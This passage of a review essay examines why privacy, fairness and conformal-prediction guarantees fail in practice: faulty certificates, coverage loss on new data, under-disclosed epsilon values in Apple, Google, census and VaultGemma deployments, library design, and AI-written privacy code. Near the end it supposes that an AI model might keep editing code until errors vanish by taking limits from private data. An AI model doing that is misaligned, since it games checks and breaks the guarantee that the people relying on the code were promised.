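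Many of these examples lie so close to the edge of the radius that they would make little practical difference. Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius will not always exclude them, because the rounding error can grow with the size of the model and the data. They recommend interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps a lower and an upper limit for every result and certifies only the radius that is safe in the worst case.

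### A filter that inflates the certificate

Developers can also invalidate a smoothing certificate by adding a step that looks sensible. Suppose the classifier discards the noisy copies it is least confident about and counts votes only among the rest. If it discards 90 per cent of the copies, and 90 per cent of the remainder vote for "cat", a developer might put p = 0.9 into the formula and get a radius of 1.28σ.

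Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, explain why this is wrong. Only 9 per cent of all the noisy copies were both kept and labelled "cat". The proof limits how fast that share can change as the image changes, but the share of copies that survive the filter changes too. If the other 1 per cent voted for "dog", the correct formula uses 0.09 and 0.01:

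radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) ≈ 0.49σ

This is less than half the radius the developer would have reported. Khilji and colleagues found this mistake in a publicly released filter, where the answer changed for some inputs inside the stated radius. Their simplest repair is to count the discarded copies in the total, which requires no extra runs of the model and doesn't change its predictions. They also prove that a different calculation can safely give a larger radius for some filters.

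### Conformal coverage on new data

Several recent studies have measured how far conformal coverage falls when new cases stop resembling the calibration data.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. The researchers set a target of 90 per cent coverage and measured coverage first on patients from the original dataset, then on a demonstration sample from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records.

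| Model | Original dataset | MIMIC-IV sample |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22.7% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% |

Tossing a coin would have given 50 per cent coverage on the hospital data, since there were only two possible answers. The two groups of patients were too different for the theorem to apply, so the result does not disprove it.

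Logistic regression also missed the target on the original data. The study attributes this to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities, but the conformal guarantee holds even when those probabilities are poor. A more likely explanation is chance, or a difference between the calibration and test patients. The random forest did well on the original data but had the lowest coverage of all the models on the hospital data, so doing well in the first test did not indicate that a model would be safe in the second.

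*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 case study, supports the same conclusion with data affected by COVID-19. The target coverage was again 90 per cent. Actual coverage ranged from 83.6 to 99.9 per cent on validation data, but from 12 to 100 per cent at test time. Developers who checked coverage only before release would have had little warning of the worst failures.

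The same study found that adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as true answers come in, could restore average coverage after a severe shift, but the prediction sets became much less informative, and the method needs those answers to work. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) tests a method for new data without true answers. The model labels the new cases itself, and the developer calibrates on those labels with an allowance for the model's uncertainty. On three standard image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the sets larger.

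Coverage can rise or fall when the mix of cases changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows coverage below the target in one test environment and above it in another. Measurements of coverage by sex, age or ethnicity are harder to find, although a fairness audit would usually compare those groups.

Results for language models can look more reassuring than they are. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a model for 88 per cent coverage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then tested it on other subjects. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum, even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. But that minimum falls as the new questions become less like the old ones. If the two sets are 0.4 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, the minimum is only about 48 per cent, so coverage can be well above it and still miss the 88 per cent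 target.

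## What deployed systems tell the public

Most people see only a product's published claim, not its code or measured error rates, and that claim may be one sentence saying that the company uses differential privacy. The sentence is true of systems with very strong protection and of systems with almost none. To judge it, a reader needs to know ε, δ and the unit of privacy, which is the data the guarantee covers, such as one person, one day of a person's activity or one record. The reader also needs to know what period the guarantee covers and who sees the data before the noise is added.

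Some claims go too far. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy doesn't promise this. With δ = 0, it limits how much a result can strengthen an attacker's suspicion:

odds after seeing the result ≤ e^ε × odds before

Suppose an attacker thinks a certain person has a 10 per cent chance of being in a database of patients. A result released at ε = 1 can raise that to at most 23 per cent. Ted points out in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that at ε = 7 it can rise to more than 99 per cent. Deployed systems often use values of ε that large.

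### The unit, the period and the people trusted

A small ε can look more protective than it is if it covers only a small unit of data. Google once shared data on city travel with researchers at ε = 0.66. According to Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, the unit was whether a user made a trip from one specific area to another in a given week. Someone who travelled between 20 different pairs of areas that week could have a total ε of 13.2. The original paper didn't state the unit, so readers could assume 0.66 covered everything about a person. Its authors published a clarification after other researchers raised the problem.

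The period a guarantee covers also matters. If a service promises ε = 1 for each day of a user's data, and someone uses it every day for a year, simple addition gives ε = 365. The probability of a year's results could then change by a factor of e^365, a number with 159 digits, so the guarantee puts no practical limit on what the whole year reveals. Each day still has an ε of 1, so a single visit to a clinic stays well hidden, but a year of weekly visits may not.

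More careful accounting still leaves a large total in this example. If δ is one in a million, a standard formula lowers it from 365 to about 283. The formula helps more when the daily ε is small. At ε = 0.1 per day, the yearly total falls from 36.5 to about 12.

Systems also differ in whom the user has to trust. In the central model, an organisation collects the raw data and adds noise to what it publishes. In the local model, each phone or computer adds noise before it sends anything, so users don't have to trust the organisation, but the results are much noisier. Google's method for finding new words typed on its Gboard keyboard has an ε of 10 in the local model, and Ted gives the corresponding central figure as 0.32. Both figures describe the same system, so a press release could quote either. Each applies to a single word, though a user may contribute up to 60 words in 60 days.

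LinkedIn lets marketers query data about the users who engage with their content. Each answer has an ε of 0.15, and a monthly cap limits each analyst to a total of 34.9. Two analysts who pool their answers could reach 69.8, and the cap resets each month.

### Apple's daily allowance

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use local differential privacy to collect some user data, but it didn't publish ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the settings by decompiling the software, reading its configuration files and testing changes to them. Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, which is normal in research. But a device could send several items a day, and the system renewed the allowance daily.

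Apple's daily limits for the four uses it had announced were two new words at ε = 2 each, one emoji at ε = 1, one search hint at ε = 1 and ten links into apps at ε = 1 each, for a total of 16. The links feature didn't yet work on Macs, so their actual maximum was 6, while an iPhone could reach 14. Unused allowance carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days and then used many, in several languages, could have 20 of them sent within two days.

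Tang and colleagues also found that a test version of the next iPhone system raised the daily limit by at least 29. They mainly objected that Apple could do this without telling anyone. RAPPOR, Google's earlier system for Chrome, was easier to check because its code was public. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, read the code and found 135 statistics that Chrome could report privately, 107 of them at the stronger of two privacy settings. Google has since retired RAPPOR.

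Apple has now published an overview and a technical paper that include its parameters. They state ε for each item sent, so readers have to multiply by the number of items allowed per day to get a daily value. Ted calculated daily values of 16 for new words, 4 for emoji, 8 for search hints, 2 for health data and 24 for two groups of Safari statistics. A user who triggered all of them could reach 54 in a day. Apple also removes identifiers and mixes reports together, which probably makes the protection stronger than these figures suggest. The daily values are higher than those from 2017, but finding them no longer requires decompiling software. For a newer feature that learns which scenes people photograph, Apple gives ε = 1 and a δ but doesn't state the unit they apply to.

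### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau has disclosed far more about its 2020 census. It explained why it adopted differential privacy, including the results of an attack on its own previous release. It also published noisy counts from before the adjustments that made the tables look consistent.

The bureau measures privacy loss with a different number, ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which gives tighter totals when an organisation publishes many noisy results. Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, give a standard conversion:

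ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

The data for redrawing electoral districts used ρ = 2.63, which converts to ε = 13.6 with δ = 0.00001 and to ε = 18.2 with δ = 0.0000000001. The noise is the same in both cases, so an organisation can report a smaller ε by accepting a larger δ. Readers therefore need to know δ to interpret ε.

The districting data was only one of six sets of tables in Ted's list. The ρ values for all six add up to 55.4, which corresponds to an ε of about 106 at the larger δ. A sharper calculation would give a lower total, and the bureau's values are also higher because it treats two datasets as neighbours when one record is changed. Still, someone who quotes only the first figure leaves out most of the privacy loss the bureau allowed.

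### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a Google language model with one billion parameters, was the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy when it was released. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word pieces), roughly 750 English words.

A sequence is not a document, and it is not a person. The training program packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It could also draw the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For k sequences, a standard rule gives a total ε of kε and a total δ of

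δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With seven copies, ε rises to 14 and δ to about 2 in 100,000. With 13 sequences, the formula gives a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. The reported figures apply to a passage that occurs once. A sharper analysis might do better, but these figures can't support a claim about someone who appears on hundreds of web pages.

The δ of 0.00000000011 should be judged against the size of the training data, which had 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. A program that published each sequence with that probability would satisfy this δ and would still be expected to expose about one sequence. DP-SGD doesn't fail in this way, but the example shows why δ should be small compared with 1/n, where n is the number of units. Khavkin and Toch mention a common rule of thumb that δ should be below 1/n², which here would be far smaller than the δ used.

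Google's report is a good example of disclosure because it states the privacy unit and warns about repeated sequences. Google also drew the training batches almost exactly as the proof assumes, which was not true of the models trained with shuffling. The researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no copying, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some passages. But VaultGemma was much less accurate than a similar model without differential privacy, scoring 11.2 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, compared with 39.8 per cent.

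A developer who can't afford to train a model from scratch may take an existing one and apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, the final training on the developer's own data. The guarantee then covers only that data. The model may already have memorised personal details from its original training, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security.

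The table compares these systems with Wikimedia's daily statistics on Wikipedia page views.

| System | Reported strength | Unit | Period | Who handles the raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, emoji | ε = 4 | One user's day | Renewed daily | The user's device |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | ε = 0.72, δ = 0.00001 | One user's day | Renewed daily | Wikimedia |
| 2020 census, districting data | ρ = 2.63 | One person | One release | Census Bureau |
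| VaultGemma | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 0.00000000011 | 1,024 tokens | Whole training run | Google |

VaultGemma's ε is much smaller than the census release's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the census figure covers a person's whole record and VaultGemma's covers a page or two of text. Wikimedia's older data have the same problem. Wikimedia used ε = 1 for both periods before 2023, but the unit protected was 300 page views a day until February 2017 and 30 afterwards. For someone who viewed 300 pages in a day, the second guarantee allows an ε of 10.

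### A public register of deployments

In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public register in which organisations would disclose their ε values and explain their choices. OpenDP now hosts one, the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry, which launched in September 2025. Each entry can record the privacy unit, the parameters, the trust assumptions, any figures released without noise and the reasons for these decisions. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde et al., 2025) reports that the registry had more than 30 entries by December 2025 and proposes that NIST take over as host.

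The prototype registry described in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* sorts entries into three tiers. Tier 1 requires only a basic description, Tier 2 adds the privacy unit and parameters, and Tier 3 adds details of the implementation and the reasoning behind it. Of the 21 entries, ten reached Tier 3, eight were in Tier 2 and three were in Tier 1. The researchers chose these deployments partly because enough public information existed, so disclosure across the industry is probably worse. A high tier also doesn't mean strong privacy, because tiers reflect the detail disclosed and not the quality of the deployment, according to OpenDP's *Deployments Registry*.

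An entry also doesn't show that the system works as described. The researchers filled in the prototype from papers and blog posts, and according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, the organisations in the live version reported their own deployments. A company with a faulty library could in good faith enter a nominal ε that its system doesn't achieve.

Ted's list has a separate section for about 15 projects that mention differential privacy but don't fully document it. Microsoft gives an ε of 4 for a feature that suggests replies to messages, but doesn't state the unit. Google says only that ε is "in the hundreds" for a system that helps Android users select text.

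Khavkin and Toch surveyed 140 commercial and government configurations and also found disclosure insufficient. They report a median ε of 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits, compared with 0.1 in academic papers. The survey converted continuing data collection to a daily ε but left one-off releases as they were. A daily ε of 2.7 adds up to 985 over a year, while a census table released once at 5.8 stays at 5.8, so the lower median for companies does not mean that they protect people better than governments do.

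*Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes how 16 practitioners responded to a prototype of the registry. They mostly looked at ε together with the privacy unit, and one said that a daily guarantee would "eventually become vacuous" against an attacker who could watch a user's data over time. The practitioners thought better of organisations that disclosed more, but they also said that an entry could attract regulators or critics, which gives a company with weak settings a reason not to submit one. Some worried that popular but poor choices would become the standard because everyone could see and copy them.

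### NIST's guidelines

Buyers can check a vendor's claim against *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), which NIST published in final form that March as Special Publication 800-226. The guidelines arrange the things to check as a pyramid, with the parameters and the unit of privacy at the top and matters such as data security and collection at the base, because a small ε gives little protection if someone can steal the raw data.

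The guidelines also describe "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into a working system. In a 2023 talk about the draft, Near and colleagues gave the security of stored data as an example. In the central model, the organisation keeps the original records, so noise in the published tables does not protect a person whose record leaks from the server.

The talk also gave systemic bias as an example. Noise of a fixed size distorts small groups more than large ones, and later adjustments can make this worse. If a statistics office changes negative counts to zero because a negative number of people makes no sense, and the noise is Laplace with scale 2, the published count will average 1 in areas where the true count is zero. A thousand areas with no members of a minority will then appear to have about 1,000 in total.

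Gary Howarth, who worked on the guidelines at NIST, said that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. But if the noise is correct, members of a small group already have the same ε as everyone else. More noise would strengthen their protection but make the figures about them even less accurate.

### Privacy theatre

Most people whose data is at stake cannot interpret privacy parameters such as ε. Song and colleagues review several studies of this. Xiong and colleagues found that explanations of differential privacy made people more willing to share their data, even though they understood the explanations poorly. Smart and colleagues found that people relied more on other things, such as trust in the organisation, than on the protection it actually offered. A company could therefore gain about as much goodwill from an ε of 10 as from an ε of 0.1, which protects people more but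 makes the company's results much less accurate.

Smart and Sarathy have both criticised releases with hidden settings as "privacy theatre". In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a standard privacy label as a remedy and single out the unit of privacy as something organisations communicate badly.

Defenders can reply that even a weak guarantee may be better than the usual alternative. *Lessons Learned* reports interviews with 24 practitioners at nine companies that had not deployed differential privacy. These companies removed names, rounded locations, replaced exact ages with ranges and dropped outliers. They could not measure how much privacy this achieved and relied on their experience of what regulators accept. An ε of 10 is a poor guarantee, but it sets a known limit on privacy loss that holds even if an attacker has information nobody anticipated.

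Published settings also let outsiders find mistakes. An energy company, OhmConnect, shared data from smart meters, and the technical paper reported an ε of 0.843. The calculation started from ε = 6.8 and allowed for the fact that only 12.4 per cent of the data was sampled, which does improve privacy. But the paper multiplied the two numbers. Ted applied the correct formula:

ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)) ≈ 4.72

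The true guarantee was more than five times weaker than the reported one, and Ted adds that it may be 6.8 if the sampling didn't match the theorem's conditions. If a company had said only "we use differential privacy", there would have been no figure for anyone to correct.

The reply is convincing only for organisations that publish ε, δ and the unit, not just the name of the method, because critics can then say that the guarantee is too weak. It is also less convincing when the total ε is very large. At ε = 54 a day, any real protection comes from measures such as removing identifiers, and the company should describe those measures rather than rely on the theorem's reputation.

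### Published audits of hiring tools

Fairness claims can be just as incomplete when the law specifies their form. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The summary compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as under the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

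If a tool gives applicants a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can miss a gap at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 10 in one group and 8 in the other. Half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only people who score above 70, it will interview 2.3 per cent of the first group and 0.6 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.27.

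The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers initially decide whether theirs do. An employer that thinks its tool is exempt publishes nothing. An applicant who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law.

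## Safeguards in library design and the evidence for them

The failures described so far don't show that developers would do better without libraries. Without a library, a developer can write the privacy code by hand, remove names and round locations as the companies in *Lessons Learned* did, or publish with no protection. Hand-written code is probably worse on average than library code. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* calls it "notoriously error-prone" and recommends vetted libraries wherever they fit, even though its audit found faults in eight libraries. A library also keeps the difficult code in one place, so specialists can inspect it and one fix reaches everyone who updates.

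The argument is weaker if the developer would otherwise have made no privacy claim. People share more data when someone explains differential privacy to them, so a broken guarantee can expose data they would not have shared without it.

Nobody appears to have run a fair test of these safeguards. Such a test would randomly assign ordinary developers to a strict library, a permissive library or no library, and give them all the same data. Specialists would then work out the actual privacy loss of each result. The test would also count the developers who gave up.

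The closest evidence comes from *DPCheatSheet* (Chu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which studied privacy code written without libraries. Six novices and three experts wrote programs to find which product types had above-average error rates, with access to ChatGPT and no time limit. All three experts succeeded, but none of the novices' programs met the privacy level its author had stated. In the restaurant trial, all six Diffprivlib users also broke the guarantee, while everything that Tumult Analytics users finished was correct. The two studies used different tasks, so this is only weak evidence that a permissive library may be little better than no library, and a strict one much better.

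### What happened with cryptographic libraries

Programmers have used cryptographic libraries for much longer than statistical safety libraries, and the early record was poor. In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013), Egele, Brumley and colleagues automatically checked 11,748 apps that used cryptographic interfaces and found at least one mistake in 10,327 of them (88 per cent). Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* reports that all 1,780 apps in a later test by Columbia University researchers broke at least one of 26 rules.

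These figures count all broken rules, including harmless ones, such as using an outdated hash function to name temporary files. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier studies with rates of 87 to 96 per cent had not examined whether the findings were valid or severe. But 820 of the 1,780 apps had an encryption key written into the program, which is hard to excuse.

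Library designers responded with simpler interfaces that leave fewer choices to the developer. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested whether this works. They assigned each of 256 Python developers to one of five libraries. Three of the libraries, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, were designed to be easy to use. The table shows results for tasks in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The odds are relative to PyCrypto, the most popular of the five.

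| Library | Odds of working code | Odds that working code was secure | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 1 | 1 | 63.9 |
| M2Crypto | 0.26 | 2.2 | 33.9 |
| cryptography.io | 1.7 | 19.3 | 67.2 |
| Keyczar | 0.10 | 24.5 | 40.8 |
| PyNaCl | 1.6 | 11.3 | 67.2 |

All three simplified libraries led to much more secure code, but Keyczar was so poorly documented that few people got it to work. Its 20 participants were assigned 40 of these tasks in total and completed 16, 12 of them securely. Those who succeeded may also have been the most capable. Developers using cryptography.io and PyNaCl were at least as successful as PyCrypto users at getting their code to work, so a more secure library doesn't have to be harder to use. Keyczar's result resembles OpenDP's in the restaurant trial, while the other two are closer to Tumult Analytics.

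Later evidence from real projects is encouraging. In *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild*, Wickert and Breitfelder (2021) found at least one misuse in 52 per cent of 895 popular Python projects, compared with up to 99.59 per cent of Java apps in earlier studies. They attribute part of the difference to better interfaces. The comparison is rough because the studies used different checking tools and examined different kinds of software.

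Hiding choices can also hide things the developer needs to know. *When Security Meets Usability* (2026) describes a study by Zeier and colleagues in which most participants got a new kind of digital signature to work without realising that it was stateful. A stateful scheme must keep a record of the one-time keys it has used. If someone clones the virtual machine, both copies have the same record and may sign with the same key. A privacy budget has a similar weakness, because an analyst who restores yesterday's backup also restores the budget spent since then.

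### Why privacy errors are harder to find

Encryption sometimes fails visibly, as when nobody can decrypt a message, but a weak cipher can go unnoticed because the message still decrypts correctly. In the experiment by Acar and colleagues, developers wrongly believed that their code was secure in 78 of 396 tasks, or about 20 per cent. Mahankali and Hallett's claim that encryption either works or fails, while differential privacy involves a continuous trade-off, is therefore only partly true.

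A weak cipher is weak in every program, however, so researchers could check thousands of apps by scanning their code with software. An upper income limit of 300,000 in a call to a privacy library may be right or wrong depending on where the analyst got it, and the same conformal call can be valid for shuffled data but invalid for data that drift. A scan of the source code can't distinguish these cases, and the output looks normal either way. Good design therefore matters more for privacy and conformal libraries than for cryptographic ones, because developers have fewer chances to notice a mistake afterwards.

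### Errors in place of warnings

A library can stop when a required setting is missing, as OpenDP does, or guess the setting and print a warning, as Diffprivlib does. In the trials, OpenDP users got far fewer wrong answers than Diffprivlib users but left more tasks unfinished.

Warnings can work if they include a fix. *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) tested warnings added to PyCrypto with 53 Python developers. Each warning identified the weak choice and the line of code, explained the possible consequences, and offered secure code to paste in. Of the developers who received these warnings, 73 per cent fixed their insecure code. The warnings did not significantly affect how usable developers found the library.

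Diffprivlib's message about "additional privacy leakage" has no such remedy. Writing one would be harder than in cryptography, where a library can always suggest a stronger cipher, because a privacy library can't suggest the right limits for a column of incomes without using the data. It could offer a private estimate of them and state how much of the privacy budget that would use. Song and colleagues recommend more expressive error messages for violations specific to differential privacy, and more emphasis on accuracy, which analysts already care about. A message could state that limits copied from the data would void the guarantee, and that limits ten times too wide would make the noise ten times larger.

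About a quarter of the developers in the PyCrypto study left their code insecure even with a good remedy. This is a strong reason to prefer an error when the guarantee has certainly failed, such as when a library takes the limits from the data.

Whether a library raises an error should depend on how the developer calls it and not on the data, because a crash caused by one person's record can leak information. Google's library was the only one in the grey-box audit that consistently handled infinite and missing values correctly, either by filtering them out or by stopping before using any privacy budget. Filtering is safer when outsiders can see whether the program stopped.

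### Interfaces built from vetted parts

OpenDP and Tumult Analytics go further by requiring users to build calculations from parts whose effect on privacy the library can track. In OpenDP, some parts transform the data and others add noise. Each part has a rule for the data it accepts and a formula for how much its output can change for a given change in its input.

Suppose an analyst wants to publish the total time that guests spent in a restaurant, with ε = 0.4 for each visit.

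1. The first part clips each visit to between 0 and 120 minutes. Adding or removing one visit still changes the data by one record.
2. The second part adds up the clipped times. It accepts only values with known limits, so the analyst can't skip the clipping. One record can now change the total by at most 120.
3. The third part adds Laplace noise. The library calculates the scale as 120/0.4 = 300 minutes.

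The analyst chooses 120 and 0.4 but never enters a sensitivity, the number that all six Diffprivlib users got wrong in the restaurant trial. The parts can still contain mistakes, as Casacuberta and colleagues found when they examined sums in OpenDP and other libraries. But specialists have only a limited number of parts to check, and checking a part benefits every calculation that uses it.

The main drawback of these frameworks is the rewriting they require. According to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, moving a large existing system to one often requires a significant rewrite, so many organisations keep their own code. Research languages such as Fuzz and Duet can prove that a whole program is private before it runs, but few people use them, partly because they would have to learn an unfamiliar language and rewrite everything in it.

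Developers also lose the protection when they need something the safe interface lacks. For encryption with a single shared key, cryptography.io has simple recipes, and the odds that working code was secure were 19 times those for PyCrypto. For tasks with separate public and private keys, the odds were only about 1.5 times as high. Acar and colleagues suspect this is because developers had to use the library's low-level "hazmat" layer. Similarly, an analyst whose privacy library has no median function might calculate the median in Pandas and add noise by guesswork.

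### Settings that the developer must declare

A library can require users to set limits on the values. The grey-box audit suggests also requiring them to specify the size of the dataset and whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record or by changing one. A surprising number of the bugs it found came from confusion over this last definition. Google's privacy accounting library and Tumult Analytics already make users choose one.

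If the definition makes the dataset's size private, the developer needs either a size that is already public or a private estimate. A private estimate has a small relative error when the dataset is large. At ε = 0.1, the noise on a count has a scale of 10, so the estimate is within 30 of the true size 95 per cent of the time. An error of 30 is 0.3 per cent of a 10,000-record dataset, but it would make the estimate useless for a dataset of 20 records.

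A required setting makes the developer enter a value, but the library can't check where the value came from. The developer can copy the column's minimum and maximum. The entered values still leave a record for a reviewer, who can ask why an upper age limit is exactly 115.

A conformal library could require similar declarations, such as whether the cases are in time order and how the developer chose the calibration data. It could then block methods that assume exchangeable data when the developer reports a time series. This would help only developers who know enough about their data to answer correctly, and nobody seems to have tested it.

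### Tests at every code change

Most software projects run automated tests whenever someone changes the code. The record-and-replay tool from the grey-box audit fits into this routine because it needs only two runs of a program and works with pytest, a standard Python testing tool. In a blog post about *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Erb and Fitzsimons report that all the audits took only a few days, although the team had no inside knowledge of the libraries, and that applying the tool to their own code took hours.

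The timing of tests also matters, because a single audit can't catch faults introduced by later changes. The sensitivity fault in Private-PGM apparently arose when someone moved correct research code into the library. A privacy test at that point would probably have caught the mistake before anyone used the new version.

In 2021, Munilla Garrido and colleagues warned of bugs in privacy libraries and recommended tools such as Google's stochastic tester, which checks a program's random output. The faults found since then suggest that many projects did not test thoroughly enough.

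The testing tool can't control the randomness in Tumult Analytics or in the parts of OpenDP written in Rust, so the two libraries with the strictest interfaces are among the hardest to test this way.

Conformal libraries are easier to test, because a programmer can simulate data with known answers. In 10,000 trials, each with a fresh calibration set and one new case, measured coverage would usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the true rate. The test would easily reveal the nine-point loss caused by leaving out the "n + 1" when there are ten calibration scores. Passing would show that the library's code is correct, but not that a product's data meet the guarantee's conditions.

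### Worked examples and common mistakes

Good documentation helps people get code to run but doesn't necessarily make it safe. In the cryptography experiment, pasting code roughly tripled the odds that a task worked. Comprehensive documentation and examples seemed to make up for a complicated interface in getting code to work, but not in making it secure.

Chu and colleagues tried a different kind of documentation, a video of an expert checking and correcting privacy code written by ChatGPT, followed by five exercises in which learners had to find the mistake in a faulty program. Twelve students received this material, and another twelve received an ordinary tutorial and quiz. All then looked for five mistakes in two new programs. The first group found 66.7 per cent of the mistakes on average, and the second found 15.0 per cent.

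The gap is large, but the comparison is biased towards the new material because the first group trained for 24 minutes, compared with 12 for the other group, and practised on the same five types of mistake that appeared in the test. The result shows that people can quickly learn to recognise known mistakes, which is useful because the same ones keep recurring.

Only three of the twelve trained students, however, noticed that a program had exceeded its privacy budget. The program published results for seven product types, and several students assumed that these involved separate people. But one person can use products of all seven types, so the privacy losses add up.

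Five of the trained students later returned to write a private analysis of their own choice with ChatGPT, and two succeeded. Another student found the results of a private regression too noisy and experimented until they looked stable. The final version added noise directly to the two columns of data, but its output looked better because it spent the full privacy budget on each column, which broke the guarantee.

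Library authors can at least say which examples are safe to copy. JAX Privacy's *Examples Guide* labels examples with a correctness status and describes one as aiming to be "a correct reference implementation". Such a label takes almost no effort to add, but it helps only if developers read it, and nobody in the income trial opened the research papers linked from the documentation.

### Who may state the guarantee

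A company can let any developer call a privacy library but allow only a qualified reviewer to publish a claim such as "ε = 1". The reviewer would check where the limits came from, what the guarantee protects and how much of the privacy budget the product uses over time. Developers could still add noise without review, but the company would not call the result differentially private.

Library designers have good reason not to rely on the developer's own judgement. In the cryptography experiment, people with a security background were no less likely than others to believe wrongly that their code was secure. The three privacy experts in the study by Chu and colleagues did much better, even when ChatGPT's first draft was wrong. One noticed that a draft protected single events and asked for a version that protected each user. All three had more than two years of research experience in differential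 privacy, whereas many of those classed as experts in the restaurant trial qualified through a short quiz.

Expertise alone isn't enough, though. The specialists who invented backpropagation clipping added noise that was 4,096 times too small, so a reviewer should run tests as well as read the code. Small companies may have to pay an outsider to do this, and some will instead make no formal claim, which is better than making a false one.

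### Code written by AI assistants

Many developers now ask an AI model to write this code. Chu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write differentially private programs that calculate averages, z-scores and an analysis of variance (a test for differences between groups). They specified ε = 1, the privacy unit and the type of neighbouring dataset, but none of the 15 programs satisfied differential privacy.

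Eight of the 15 programs exceeded the privacy budget. One spent ε = 1 on each of seven product types, for a total of ε = 7. That allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 1,100 instead of 2.7. The researchers then described five common mistakes to the model, with code examples, and asked it to check its work. It corrected all five programs that computed averages but none of the other ten.

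Newer models are much better at the underlying reasoning. *DPrivBench* asks whether a described algorithm satisfies a stated guarantee. On 588 questions about textbook methods, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort answered 99.5 per cent correctly. On 125 questions drawn from research papers, the best model, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, answered 88 per cent correctly. Its most dangerous errors were approvals of faulty algorithms, about nine of the 83 in a typical run.

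Nearly every model failed a question that involved the same confusion as the students' budget error. In the question, an algorithm divides a dataset into groups and publishes a private result for each. If no two groups overlap, each person's data is used in only one result, so the privacy losses don't accumulate. But only consecutive groups were guaranteed not to overlap, so the same person could be in the first and third. Of the leading models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified this problem, in one of five attempts.

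The benchmark's answer to another question is doubtful. The algorithm adds up everyone's clipped values except the last person's, which according to the benchmark doubles the sensitivity. But if the records stay in order, removing one person still changes the sum by at most the clipping limit, so the noise is sufficient and nearly all the models were right to call the algorithm private.

Examples can help models too. On one type of textbook question, a single worked answer raised GPT-5's accuracy at minimal reasoning effort from 57 to 74 per cent. Library authors who publish correct examples may therefore improve the code that AI assistants write, at least with weaker models.

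Neither study tested whether models call privacy libraries correctly, and neither covered fairness or conformal code. Chu and colleagues left libraries out because so little public code used them that models could not reliably write calls that ran. A strict library could prevent many of GPT-4o's mistakes by calculating the sensitivity itself and stopping when the privacy budget runs out. But an assistant that keeps changing the code until the errors disappear might fill in missing limits with the column's minimum and maximum. In three of its 15 programs, GPT-4o took a setting directly from the private data.

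## Assurance claims about AI systems

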